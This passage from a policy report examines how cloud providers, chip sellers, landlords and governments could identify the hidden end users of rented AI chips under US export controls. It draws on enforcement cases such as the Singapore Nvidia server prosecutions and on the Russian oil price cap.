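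Microsoft reported itself and paid $2.98 million to OFAC and, after a credit for that settlement, about $350,000 to BIS. It deactivated the license keys, disciplined or dismissed the employees, and began screening customers continuously instead of only at each sale. Before it stopped new sales in Russia in 2022, it cut the number of resellers there and required a review of the ultimate customer before signing service contracts.

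The penalties were low for companies of this size. Microsoft's payment to OFAC was about a quarter of the value of the sales and less than 1% of the $405 million legal maximum. Leniency makes sense if it encourages companies to report violations that nobody else would find. But a company that expects such a small penalty has little financial reason to question a reseller's paperwork beforehand, apart from avoiding the cost of investigating and fixing violations later.

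### The Singapore prosecution

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so sending Nvidia servers on to a buyer that the United States restricts isn't in itself a crime there, but lying to the supplier can be. The end-user statement is therefore central to the prosecution that began in February 2025 with charges against three men.

The Aperia companies, a Singapore group, bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Prosecutors allege that three senior officers conspired to tell these suppliers falsely, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would be the end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

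Another man allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to others, and that he was an employee of the company. Police say he controlled it. A plan to lease out servers explains why a company with no AI work of its own would want them, and a supplier that accepts this explanation won't expect the buyer to be the user.

In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that he held senior positions at two firms that acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. He faces 41 charges for allegedly consenting to money laundering by those firms, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). Five people and six companies now face charges, and the cases are pending. Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reported in July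 that the former chief executive and the three Aperia companies are contesting all of their charges. Their lawyers said the transactions had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions and asked that "regulatory flux" be taken into account.

If the allegations are true, the false statements worked for over a year, and an anonymous tip started the investigation. The suppliers had only the buyers' claim to be the end users. Resale invoices for 917 servers would contradict that claim, but they were in the buyers' files.

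Singapore's separate inquiry into Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to prove that a declaration is false. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia. To find out whether they had gone on elsewhere, police needed records from the country the servers came from and the countries they went to. The ministry says Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to US authorities produced little. Police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over the declarations, though they warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since February 2025.

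### The oil price cap

Western governments tested signed declarations on a much larger scale when they capped the price of Russian oil. From December 5, 2022, companies in the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia could ship, insure or finance Russian crude for buyers elsewhere only if those buyers paid $60 a barrel or less. Caps on refined products followed in February 2023. Insurers and shipowners don't normally see what the buyer paid, so the governments based each party's record-keeping duties on its access to the price.

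| Party | Access to the price | Record it had to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Oil traders and commodity brokers | Direct | Invoices, contracts or receipts showing the price |
| Banks, ship agents and customs brokers | Sometimes, on request | Price documents if they could get them, otherwise a signed attestation from the customer |
| Insurers and shipowners | Usually none | A signed attestation from the customer |

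US rules required companies to keep these records for five years. The authorities wouldn't penalize a company that relied in good faith on a false attestation (a "safe harbor"). At first, an insurer could accept one attestation for a whole policy year.

The attestations were easiest to believe when oil was already selling below the price cap, which is when they mattered least. In early 2023 Russia's main export grade, Urals, sold for less than the $60 cap. But economists at the Kyiv School of Economics compared customs and shipping data for the first quarter and found that oil from the Pacific port of Kozmino sold for well over $60, although about half of the cargoes used Western ships or insurance. In April OFAC warned US companies that customers might be giving them false or incomplete documents. Urals rose above the cap that summer, and in October OFAC sanctioned the owners of two tankers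 that had used US services while carrying oil priced above $75 a barrel in one case and above $80 in the other.

This is good evidence that companies broke the cap, but mostly indirect evidence of falsified attestations. If a cargo sold for $80 and a Western insurer covered the voyage, either somebody gave the insurer a false attestation, the insurer never got one, or the insurer knew about the breach and didn't care. Governments have published very little of the paperwork that would show which of these happened.

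In December 2023 the governments tightened the rules to require insurers and shipowners to obtain a new attestation each time a ship loaded Russian oil, and traders to provide an itemized list of freight, insurance and other costs on request. The list was meant to expose inflated freight charges. A seller could invoice oil at $58 a barrel and add $20 for freight that cost $8, so that the buyer in effect paid $70 for the oil.

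Requiring a new attestation for each cargo makes it harder to sign once and forget about the price cap, but the insurer still can't see the price. In 2024 the main association of ship insurers complained to the British Parliament about relying on attestations it couldn't verify, and said that about 800 tankers had left its members since the cap began. Many sellers had moved to the "shadow fleet" of older tankers with non-Western owners and insurers, which needed no attestation, so the stricter rules covered a shrinking share of the trade. Compute customers can't avoid the remote access rule as easily, because it applies to the chip wherever it goes.

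### When a declaration works

These cases suggest that a declaration is useful when its signer can be punished for lying, when somebody can check it against another record, and when the party relying on it loses something if it is false.

Punishment and checking can partly replace each other. Suppose the consultancy in the running example adds 10% to the $13 million annual cost of the servers and so earns $1.3 million by hiding the developer. If it has a 5% chance of being caught, the loss if caught must reach $26 million to cancel out the gain from lying. If the chance is 50%, a loss of $2.6 million is enough. A consultancy with only $2 million to lose would need to face at least a 65% chance of being caught. Fines and lawsuits therefore don't deter small companies much unless detection is likely, and a front company may have nothing to lose. Personal criminal liability, as in Singapore,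 helps if the signer can be found and brought to court.

A signed declaration has to be checked against a record the signer doesn't control. Morrison Foerster reports that Janford Realtor, a Florida company, allegedly bought AI chips for China using fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Comparing the certificate with those contracts would have seemed to confirm the lie, but asking why a realtor needed AI chips might have exposed it. Somebody also has to do the comparison. SAP and Microsoft had, or could easily have collected, much of the information that contradicted their resellers.

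It is harder to decide how much the party relying on a declaration should lose if it is false. The safe harbor for oil protected insurers that acted in good faith even if the attestation was false, so they had little reason to look further. Without any protection, careful insurers might have refused all Russian oil, including the oil that the governments wanted to keep on the market. A reasonable compromise is to protect a company that was deceived but not one that ignored contrary evidence in its own files.

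Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed are consistent with the idea that sellers check customers more carefully when they are at risk themselves. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list a month after US investigators asked for its sales records, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The government's statement doesn't explain Nvidia's decision, which the authorities' visit to Megaspeed could also have prompted.

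### The declarations in the running example

Suppose the Chinese developer's 512 Blackwell chips are in a data center outside the United States. The cloud firm tells the server maker that it has no large Chinese customers, the reseller assures the cloud firm that no user is headquartered in China, and the consultancy tells the reseller that the servers are for "client projects".

| Declaration | Can the signer be punished? | What could contradict it? | What does the recipient lose if it is false? |
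|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm to server maker | Yes, it has assets and needs more chips | The cloud firm's leases and network records, which the server maker doesn't have | Little directly, though it may face an investigation |
| Reseller to cloud firm | Yes, it could lose the servers and be sued | The engineers' internet addresses, if they connect directly | Possibly its future supply of chips |
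| Consultancy to reseller | Only slightly, if it has few assets | The developer's contract and payments, which only the consultancy has | Little, as long as the rent arrives |

The consultancy's declaration is the weakest of the three, and the other two depend on it. It truthfully says the servers are for a client, so no court could punish the consultancy for making it. The reseller and the cloud firm may be wrong without lying, because nobody has told them about the developer.

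The cloud firm could ask the consultancy for a more specific declaration, addressed to the cloud firm itself. In it, a director would name the company paying for the capacity, the employer of each person with a login, and the places they will connect from. The cloud firm could compare these places with its network records and ask for a bank statement showing the developer's payments. In England, a director who knowingly gave false answers to keep the lease could be prosecuted for fraud.

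An honest consultancy would then have to either get the developer's permission to disclose its name or give up the servers. A dishonest one could still invent a client, but would also have to arrange payments in that client's name. The cloud firm should ask for the declaration before it hands over the servers, because insisting on an answer afterward would put $1.1 million a month at risk.

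## Monitoring use after the sale and responding to warning signs

A declaration that is true when a director signs it can become false within six months. Suppose the AI developer in the running example is British. It might finish training early and pass its servers to another company for the rest of the lease. A company in Shenzhen might buy the developer. Or the developer might start training models for a Chinese customer. In each case the cloud firm would have the same lease and receive the same monthly payment from its reseller, but somebody in the chain might now need a license under the remote access rule.

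Some customers reach a legal threshold only as they grow. Heim and Egan recommend automatic warnings at set fractions of the threshold, such as 50% and 80%. They proposed this for a threshold on total computation, but it also suits a limit on hardware. A customer using eight-chip Blackwell servers would set off the first warning at its 21st server and the second at its 34th. The remote access rule applies from the 42nd, so the operator would have time to find out where the customer is headquartered.

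### The May 2025 warning signs

BIS's May 2025 guidance lists 11 red flags for companies that sell AI chips and servers to watch for. The table groups them by what they test and shows which parties in a rental chain can see each one.

| What it tests | Warning sign | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The customer has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from its other versions | Anyone who knows the customer's name |
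| Identity | The customer won't say where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the seller can't find out | Whoever signs a contract with the customer |
| Identity | A cloud provider can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Its suppliers, if they ask |
| Premises | The customer gives only a home address for an order too large for personal use | The seller |
| Premises | Nobody will say where the chips will go | The seller |
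| Premises | The address matches or resembles that of a party on a US government screening list | Anyone who has the address |
| Premises | The reported end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Anyone who has the address |
| Premises | The buyer is in a country that needs a license for these chips | The seller |
| Technical fit | The data center can't affirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | The landlord, and a seller that asks |
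| Technical fit | The recipient is in a business, such as freight forwarding, that rarely needs many AI chips | The seller and the carrier |
| Buying history | The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or has bought many more since | Chip makers and server makers |

None of the 11 signs concerns payment. An older BIS list, which the guidance also tells companies to use, includes a customer who offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance. The documented cases suggest signs that fit compute better, such as a prepayment as large as Apex's to Megaspeed, or money from a company with no role in the contract. Only the parties to a payment and their banks can see it, so the cloud firm would not know if an unrelated party started paying the consultancy's bills to the reseller.

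Most of the signs also concern the seller's own customer. In the running example, a server maker that checked the cloud firm for them would find little wrong, because the firm has a website, a data center and enough power. The consultancy might show several of the signs, but only the reseller deals with it. The cloud firm should therefore check both the reseller and the reseller's customers against the list.

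### Periodic checks

A cloud firm that owns its chips can start by checking the serial numbers of its installed servers against its purchase invoices, and the number of installed chips against the number it bills for. If it has 1,024 chips installed and bills for 960, the other 64 should be idle. The eight servers holding them would draw about 112 kilowatts at full load, so a power reading can show whether they are in use. If they are, the firm's own engineers may be testing something, or somebody may be using chips that don't appear in the accounts. A count can reveal missing or unbilled hardware, but it can't show whether a customer has sub-let its chips.

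The operator should also check that a tenant's spending still makes sense for its business. At $3 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost about $138,000 a month, which a small software company might be able to afford. If the same company starts renting 512 chips, at $1.1 million a month, without new investors, a new product or new hires, the operator should ask who is paying. A colocation landlord can similarly compare a tenant's power use with the business it publicly describes.

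BIS calls site visits a best practice for suppliers and suggests independent certified auditors as an alternative. Visitors can read serial numbers, check that the machines are running and see whether the building has enough power and cooling for them. They learn much less about who uses the chips, and the visits to Megaspeed's sites didn't even establish whether its hardware had gone to China.

Reviewing administrator accounts brings the operator closer to identifying the end user. The operator lists everyone who can create logins or install software, asks who employs them, and looks for changes since the last review. An email address at an unfamiliar company is worth asking about, as is a group of new administrators added in the same week. The operator can find a virtual machine account's administrators in its own system, but on a bare-metal lease it has to ask the lessee for the list and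 compare it with other records, such as support requests and the IP addresses people connect from.

A cloud firm can also ask a reseller for a sample of customer files, if its contract gives it audit rights. It should first get a list of all the reseller's customers and the number of chips each one rents. If a reseller rents 512 chips and its customers account for 448, either 64 chips are idle or the list is incomplete. The cloud firm then chooses the files itself, taking those of all the largest customers and a random selection of the others. It contacts a few of these customers directly in case the reseller fabricated their files for the audit. In the running example, the list would show a single consultancy renting all 512 chips, which is reason enough to ask for the name of the consultancy's client.

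For a large lease, it seems reasonable to run these checks every quarter and whenever the payer, the owner or the size of the order changes.

### How many warnings are false

Suppose 20 of a provider's 10,000 tenants conceal the real user, and the provider runs a check that catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of honest tenants. The check flags 16 of the 20, along with about 200 honest tenants. Only about 7% of the flagged tenants are concealing the real user, because honest tenants outnumber the others by 499 to 1. The error rates are invented for illustration, and real ones could be much worse.

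A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would again flag about 13 of the 16 concealed users but only four of the 200 honest tenants. About three-quarters of the tenants that fail both checks would be concealing a user, but the provider would miss about seven of the 20 concealed users instead of four.

Independent checks are hard to find. If a provider checks a company's website and its registration date, an honest new start-up may well fail both. Suppose half of the 200 honest tenants who failed the first check also fail the second. The provider then flags 100 honest tenants and 13 concealed users, so only 11% of the tenants it flags are concealed users. Combining payment records with a review of administrator logins would probably work better, because the two come from different sources and go wrong for different reasons.

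BIS's two warning signs about buying history would work poorly as a first check. They apply to any company that first bought advanced chips after October 2022 and any earlier buyer that has greatly increased its orders since then, which together make up most of the AI industry.

The provider can improve its results by checking the tenants most likely to conceal someone. If 15 of the 20 concealed users are among 500 tenants that rent through resellers, the original check would catch 12 of the 15 and wrongly flag about 10 honest tenants, so more than half of the flags would be right. The provider should also record why it cleared a tenant. If it ran the original check every quarter and honest tenants failed at random, about 775 of them would have at least one false alarm within a year.

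### Responding to a warning

A tenant flagged only once is probably honest, so the operator should ask for an explanation. The question should be specific, such as who employs the two administrators who joined in March, or why a different company paid the June invoice. An honest tenant can usually answer within a few days. The operator should set a deadline and compare the answer with a record the tenant didn't write.

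If the tenant misses the deadline, or its answer contradicts the records, the operator can **restrict** the account. The tenant can continue its existing work but can't get more chips or add administrators. On bare-metal servers, the operator can't stop the lessee from creating logins, but it can refuse to supply more servers.

The operator can then **suspend** access. A developer normally saves copies of a model during training, so a short pause may waste only a few hours of computation, but a company that serves customers from rented chips goes offline immediately. About a quarter of the tenants that failed both checks in the example were honest, so the operator should look for direct evidence about the user before it suspends anyone. It shouldn't wait if it has good evidence that the servers are running a stolen model, since the thief may need only a few days. It also can't wait for an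 answer if it already knows of an export violation, because General Prohibition Ten would apply to the operator itself.

The next step is to **report** the matter to the authorities, as far as privacy law allows. By then, the operator will have more to tell them than it did after the first flag. In a serious case, it may be better to call them before suspending the account, because investigators sometimes prefer to watch a suspect who doesn't know about the investigation.

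The operator should start preserving records when it first questions a tenant, because a tenant that realizes it is under suspicion may delete files. Operators also normally wipe a server's disks before giving the machine to another customer, and may keep network logs for only a few weeks. The operator should suspend both routines for that tenant and copy the tenant's invoices, login records and support requests. US export rules already require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years.

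### Suspicious activity reports

US banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more under the regulation in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must file a report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that is out of character for the customer, if it can find no reasonable explanation.

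The bank has 30 days from detecting the facts to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. It must keep the supporting documents for five years and must not tell the customer about the report. If someone demands the report in a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse.

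Congress has protected banks and their employees from civil liability for these reports since 1992. FinCEN publicized a 2004 case in Texas that reaffirmed the protection. But the protection may not be absolute, since some courts have required the bank to act in good faith, according to the law firm Willkie.

Cloud providers have no general equivalent of banks' duty to report suspicious activity. The closest thing to it was a 2024 Commerce Department proposal that would have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, whether or not anything about those customers was suspicious. According to Gibson Dunn, a provider would have had to report only what it knew or was aware was highly probable, whereas a bank must report even if it has only a reason to suspect.

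The proposed duty also appeared to conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) explain that the act covers companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, which is very close to the proposal's definition of IaaS. These companies can't give the government customer records without legal process, such as a subpoena, unless the customer consents or a narrow exception applies. The emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Commerce can't override a statute with a regulation, and it didn't mention the problem in its proposal.

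CDT (2024), a US digital rights group, made the same objection. It added that investigators can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena but may need a court order for IP address records. It also thought the duty was far too broad, because Commerce's description of a model that "could be used" in cyberattacks might fit almost any large model.

The act also restricts voluntary reports, so a US cloud firm that suspects a customer can't simply send Commerce the customer's records. It can get the reseller's consent in the lease, but it isn't clear that this would cover records about the consultancy or the developer. The act also lets a provider disclose records to protect its own rights or property, which might help if a customer opened an account by fraud. If investigators already know about the customer, they can require the provider to preserve its records for 90 days while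 they seek a subpoena or court order. Server makers and colocation landlords know less about the user but can report more freely, because the act doesn't cover a server maker's sales records and probably doesn't cover a landlord's visitor logs.

Companies can also report their own violations to BIS. BIS drew attention to this procedure in its May 2026 guidance, according to an alert on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. Self-reporting helped SAP and Microsoft, but the procedure isn't designed for reporting suspicions about somebody else, and it doesn't give a cloud firm the protection a bank has if a customer sues.

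Congress already requires online service providers, including cloud storage companies, to report to a national clearinghouse any child sexual abuse material they discover, a system similar to the banks'. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for these reports, and another law limits the providers' liability. Congress could pass similar provisions for reports about hidden users of AI chips.

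It would have to choose the standard carefully, because companies that fear penalties for missing something tend to report too much. US financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. FinCEN (2025) published answers to common questions in October to help firms focus on the activity most useful to law enforcement. According to Mondaq, one answer confirmed that firms needn't document a decision not to file. If the provider with 10,000 tenants reported every tenant that failed its first check, investigators would receive about 12 reports on honest companies for each useful one. If it reported only tenants that failed two independent checks, investigators would receive about three useful reports for each mistaken one.

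### Privacy, encryption and control of the servers

More monitoring requires providers to keep more information about honest customers. CDT objected that the 2024 proposal's record-keeping was out of proportion to the risk and that the records would attract hackers. It wanted providers to destroy documents promptly after confirming that a customer was American. Investigators would prefer that providers keep everything, so a reasonable compromise is to delete sensitive records on a schedule, subject to any legal duty to keep them, and suspend deletion only for tenants with an unanswered question.

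Heim and Egan prefer measurements that don't reveal a customer's code or data. For example, an operator that runs the network could notice a change in traffic when a customer switches between serving a model to the public and training one. A model that answers the public's questions sends a steady stream of replies to many internet addresses and is often less busy at night, while a large training run keeps most of its traffic inside the cluster and uses the links between chips heavily. Such a change would give the operator some basis to question a customer who claims the remote access rule's exception for recommender systems, but it wouldn't disprove the claim, because companies have to train recommender systems too.

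They also suggest that providers tell Commerce every six months how much compute they have contracted to each region, which wouldn't require naming anyone. To find customers who split their orders among providers, the providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. This works only if the customer gives each provider the same identity.

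Encryption hides the content of network traffic but normally leaves its volume and the addresses at each end visible. Confidential computing prevents the operator from reading a machine's memory. Neither interferes with counting chips or checking payments. The customer's control of a bare-metal server is a bigger obstacle to identifying the user than either.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the Commerce Department that good cybersecurity practices would be more effective than identity checks. That is plausible for hacking, because victims complain and attacks often produce unusual traffic. It is less convincing for a developer who hides their identity while training a model, because their servers behave much like an honest developer's.

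A thief running a stolen model would be even harder to notice. One or two servers cost little, and their traffic may look like that of any small company with a chatbot. The model's owner could warn cloud companies about the theft, but an operator that can't read the server's memory couldn't directly tell which model was running.

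## Deciding which party should carry the duty to identify

A company in a rental chain seldom profits from identifying the end user, because the check costs money and may lose the company a customer. Governments that want end users identified therefore have to choose a party to do it and give that party a reason to do it properly.

### Gatekeepers

Lawyers call this kind of rule gatekeeper liability. A gatekeeper is a third party that can block misconduct by refusing to take part, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. The law penalizes it for letting the misconduct through. Reinier Kraakman, an American law professor, set out the theory in *Gatekeepers* (1986) and thought such liability made sense under four conditions:

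- penalties on the wrongdoers themselves don't deter enough of the misconduct
- gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it
- gatekeepers can stop it reliably, even though wrongdoers will look for a way around them
- the law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Hidden rentals easily meet the conditions of weak deterrence and weak private motives, because a foreign developer behind a front company is hard to punish and an operator that gets its rent on time has little reason to look further. Parties differ in whether they can stop hidden rentals reliably and cheaply. Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away at the start, from "chaperones", who watch them during a continuing relationship. A chip seller is mostly a bouncer, while a cloud operator can be a chaperone.

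For a rental chain, the theory suggests asking what each party knows, whether it can refuse service, what it could lose, what the check would cost and whether it gains by not knowing who the end user is. A party can gain by not knowing because US export rules use a "knowledge" standard.

| Party | Knows the end user? | Can refuse service? | Has something to lose? | Cost of checking | Gains by not knowing? |
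|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Only if the buyer says | Before delivery, or by withholding later orders | A great deal | Low per chip | Yes, it sells more |
| Chip owner | Knows its lessee | Can end the lease | The chips | Low | Yes, the rent continues |
| Colocation landlord | Knows its tenant | Only to the whole tenant | The building | High, as it starts with so little | Somewhat |
| Cloud operator | Knows the account holder | Within minutes | Its future supply of chips | Low for large leases, high for small accounts | Yes, the rent continues |
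| Reseller | Knows its own customer | Yes, but a rival may accept | Often very little | Lowest | Yes, discretion may be what it sells |
| Government | Only what others report | Can refuse a license | Little | Falls on taxpayers and applicants | No |

### Chip sellers

Chip sellers have the most leverage while chips are scarce, because a cloud company that can't get Nvidia's next generation will soon lose customers to one that can. A government would also have only a few large sellers to supervise. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would use this leverage by requiring export-controlled chips to have location verification and requiring sellers to tell BIS about suspected diversion. Nvidia has opposed building remote controls into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them.

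The main problem is that a seller can't see what happens to its chips after delivery. Heim and Egan, comparing chip sales with cloud services, argue that a sale lets a government control only the first country of destination and the first buyer. A location check wouldn't solve this in a rental chain, because it would give the same result for a chip in Jakarta whoever logs in.

Nvidia also has money at stake in its customers' success. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the company as something of a central bank for neoclouds because it backs both the firms and demand for their services. If a neocloud lost its largest customer after an identity check, Nvidia might have to cover part of the loss. Nvidia might still act on a suspicious customer, but this exposure is a reason not to leave the decision to Nvidia alone.

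### Chip owners and landlords

In many chains the owner of the chips also operates the cloud, so a separate duty on owners matters only when someone buys servers and leases them to another company to run. Such an owner has valuable servers to lose and can repossess them. The November 2026 remote access rule already places duties on data center owners as well as operators. But the owner may be a finance company, or one that exists only to hold the chips as security for a loan. It would have no engineers and no contact with users, so it would have to pay the operator to do the check.

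A colocation landlord is the easiest party for a host government to punish because it can't move its building to another country. Landlords are especially common in Southeast Asia. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) links to an analysis in which only 16% of the region's data centers are self-built. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) puts the US figure at 48% of live capacity.

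However, a landlord knows little about who uses its tenants' machines, and its only real sanction is to cut off the tenant. In the running example, the landlord would have to shut down all 1,024 of the cloud firm's chips to stop a developer from using 512 of them. The landlord could reasonably have a smaller duty, such as confirming who its tenant is and how many servers the tenant has installed. An inspector could compare the landlord's server count with the cloud firm's own.

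### Cloud operators and the Egan and Heim proposal

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government give the duty to compute providers, meaning mainly cloud operators. The government would set a threshold in total operations, near the amount needed to train the leading models of the time, and revise it regularly. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to verify the customer's incorporation, directors and beneficial owners, and ask what the compute was for.

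The provider would also report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggested the profile might include strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than leading models need. A customer whose funding was unclear might have to explain it or lose access. The Commerce Department would build a team with the technical knowledge to run the scheme.

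An operator suits this role because it measures each customer's use for billing and can stop the service at any time. The market is also fairly concentrated. In early 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of a global IaaS market worth roughly $180 billion, according to Allison and Triolo. Egan and Heim expected the checks to cost little, since few customers would reach the threshold and the operators serving them could afford the expense. Microsoft itself had called for a KYC program.

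The i2Coalition and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce criticized the broader rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Their complaints are weaker against a scheme that covers only a few very large customers.

The high threshold that keeps the proposal's burden low also makes it a poor way to find hidden users. Heim and Egan supported starting at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The 512 chips in the running example would take almost three years to reach that threshold at full speed, and a thief running a stolen model on one server would never come close. The threshold was reasonable for the proposal's purpose, which was to show the government who was training the most advanced models, but a scheme for identifying end users would need a much lower one.

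Resellers and split orders further complicate the duty to identify customers. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate sub-lessors "where relevant". On a bare-metal lease this is nearly always relevant, and the lessee controls the logins. They also propose that providers share information about customers who split a project among several clouds. US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so they ask the government to publish guidance on what it would allow.

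### Resellers

The intermediary that signs with the developer knows the developer's name, which the other parties don't. It can also ask for documents in the developer's own language and has probably already met some of the people involved. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal relied on this when it required foreign resellers to run their own identification programs.

Resellers do badly on Kraakman's reliability condition. A developer that one reseller turns away can try others until it finds a careless or dishonest one, just as people seeking front companies can shop around among incorporation agents. Fines do little to deter a reseller with no assets, and a reseller known for asking questions may lose business to one that doesn't ask. Governments could make resellers more reliable by licensing them and requiring a deposit that resellers forfeit for false records, though small honest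 resellers would find the deposit hardest to afford.

### A government license or register

A government agency doesn't depend on rental income and can add up one customer's orders from competing operators, which none of the companies can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses an international register of AI chips as one way for governments to know who holds them. A register of large rentals could go further and list the declared end user of each cluster. Under the remote access rule, license applicants already have to explain whom the chips will serve.

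But an agency learns only what applicants tell it, and it would need many more staff to check their answers. In the mid-2020s, a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. An agency also could not rule on every small rental in advance, because ordinary customers start and stop cloud servers in minutes. Licensing suits a few hundred large clusters better, and a register would need to accept automatic reports from operators.

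### Nvidia's limit and the sellers' refusals

Chip sellers have begun to restrict whom cloud companies serve, though no rule specifically requires them to. In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), the limit applied only to new contracts, and salespeople passed it on by word of mouth. Five people described the limit to the newspaper, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

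After the remote access rule took effect on November 19, some sellers of Nvidia chips went further and now refuse to supply a neocloud that will rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nvidia also reportedly wants each neocloud's customer list, with every customer's capacity needs, before it allocates chips, according to The Information (cited in Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia declined to comment. The customer list is the most useful of these measures for finding end users, but if a listed customer is a reseller, Nvidia will know no more than the neocloud does about who uses the chips.

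Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia wouldn't allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which relays another Financial Times report. Nvidia told local partners the halt was temporary, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

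Citi, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three large banks have also told data center clients to disclose who ultimately uses their AI chips and to prove that they comply with the new rules, according to CFi.CN's *AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户* (2026). The banks are focusing on neoclouds. Malaysia's Maybank is reviewing its loans, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres* (2026). Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, Megaspeed's former landlord, according to Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*.

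The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that some lenders want to see a US export license before a borrower can draw money to buy chips. A lender is well placed to ask because it can withhold money before the chips arrive and demand regular reports until the borrower repays the loan. It can do neither when a company's customer pays for the chips in advance, as Alibaba's subsidiary Apex reportedly did with Megaspeed.

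Within days, sellers offered thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, that they had meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that the president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, attributed the surge directly to the rule. Asian data centers also began trying to broker their spare capacity to US customers.

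Rental prices fell less. On an index from the start-up Liquid Compute, the price of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, which was still 58% above the $4.55 of a year earlier. The company's chief executive told The Business Times that prices had already been falling during October, so the rule can't explain the whole decline. Liquid Compute is building an exchange for computing capacity, so it has an interest in publicity about prices. Its figures show that owners of spare chips are finding other customers quite easily, but they don't show how many Chinese users lost access.

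All this trading makes end users harder to trace for a while. A server maker's records may list a data center in Malaysia that has since sold the servers, and a neocloud in Singapore may now deal with an American broker instead of a known Chinese tenant. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes a reseller that offered such servers to Russian buyers. Sellers that refuse a customer should therefore ask what will happen to the chips that customer already has.

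### Whether a sales ban replaces identification

A ban on selling to companies with Chinese users can't work unless those companies know who their users are. Suppose the developer in the running example is Chinese and the cloud firm rents its other 512 chips to British customers. Exactly half of its chips then serve a Chinese company. That breaks Nvidia's limit if the firm must sell 51% of its services to non-Chinese customers, but not if Nvidia refuses only firms that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, as Stan's later article describes it. But the firm's records show a British reseller as the customer for the developer's chips, so it could honestly report that it has no Chinese customers.

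The refusals also weaken developers' incentive to identify themselves. BIS will consider applications for large rentals to Chinese companies case by case, so an honest developer can give its name and ask for a license. But if no seller will supply chips for that developer even with a license, it gains nothing by giving its name. A company like INF Tech, which could rent openly until November, now has a much stronger reason to find a consultancy that won't name it.

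A developer can also afford to pay a front company well. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that B300 servers sell there for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. At $7.19 per chip-hour, renting the eight chips in a typical server costs about $504,000 a year. The $3.4 million price of one smuggled server would therefore cover more than six years' rent, or about three years if the developer paid a front company double the market rate.

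The earlier calculation about a lying consultancy assumed a 10% markup. If hidden users paid double, the consultancy would gain $13 million a year instead of $1.3 million. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, the loss needed to deter it would be $26 million, ten times as much as before.

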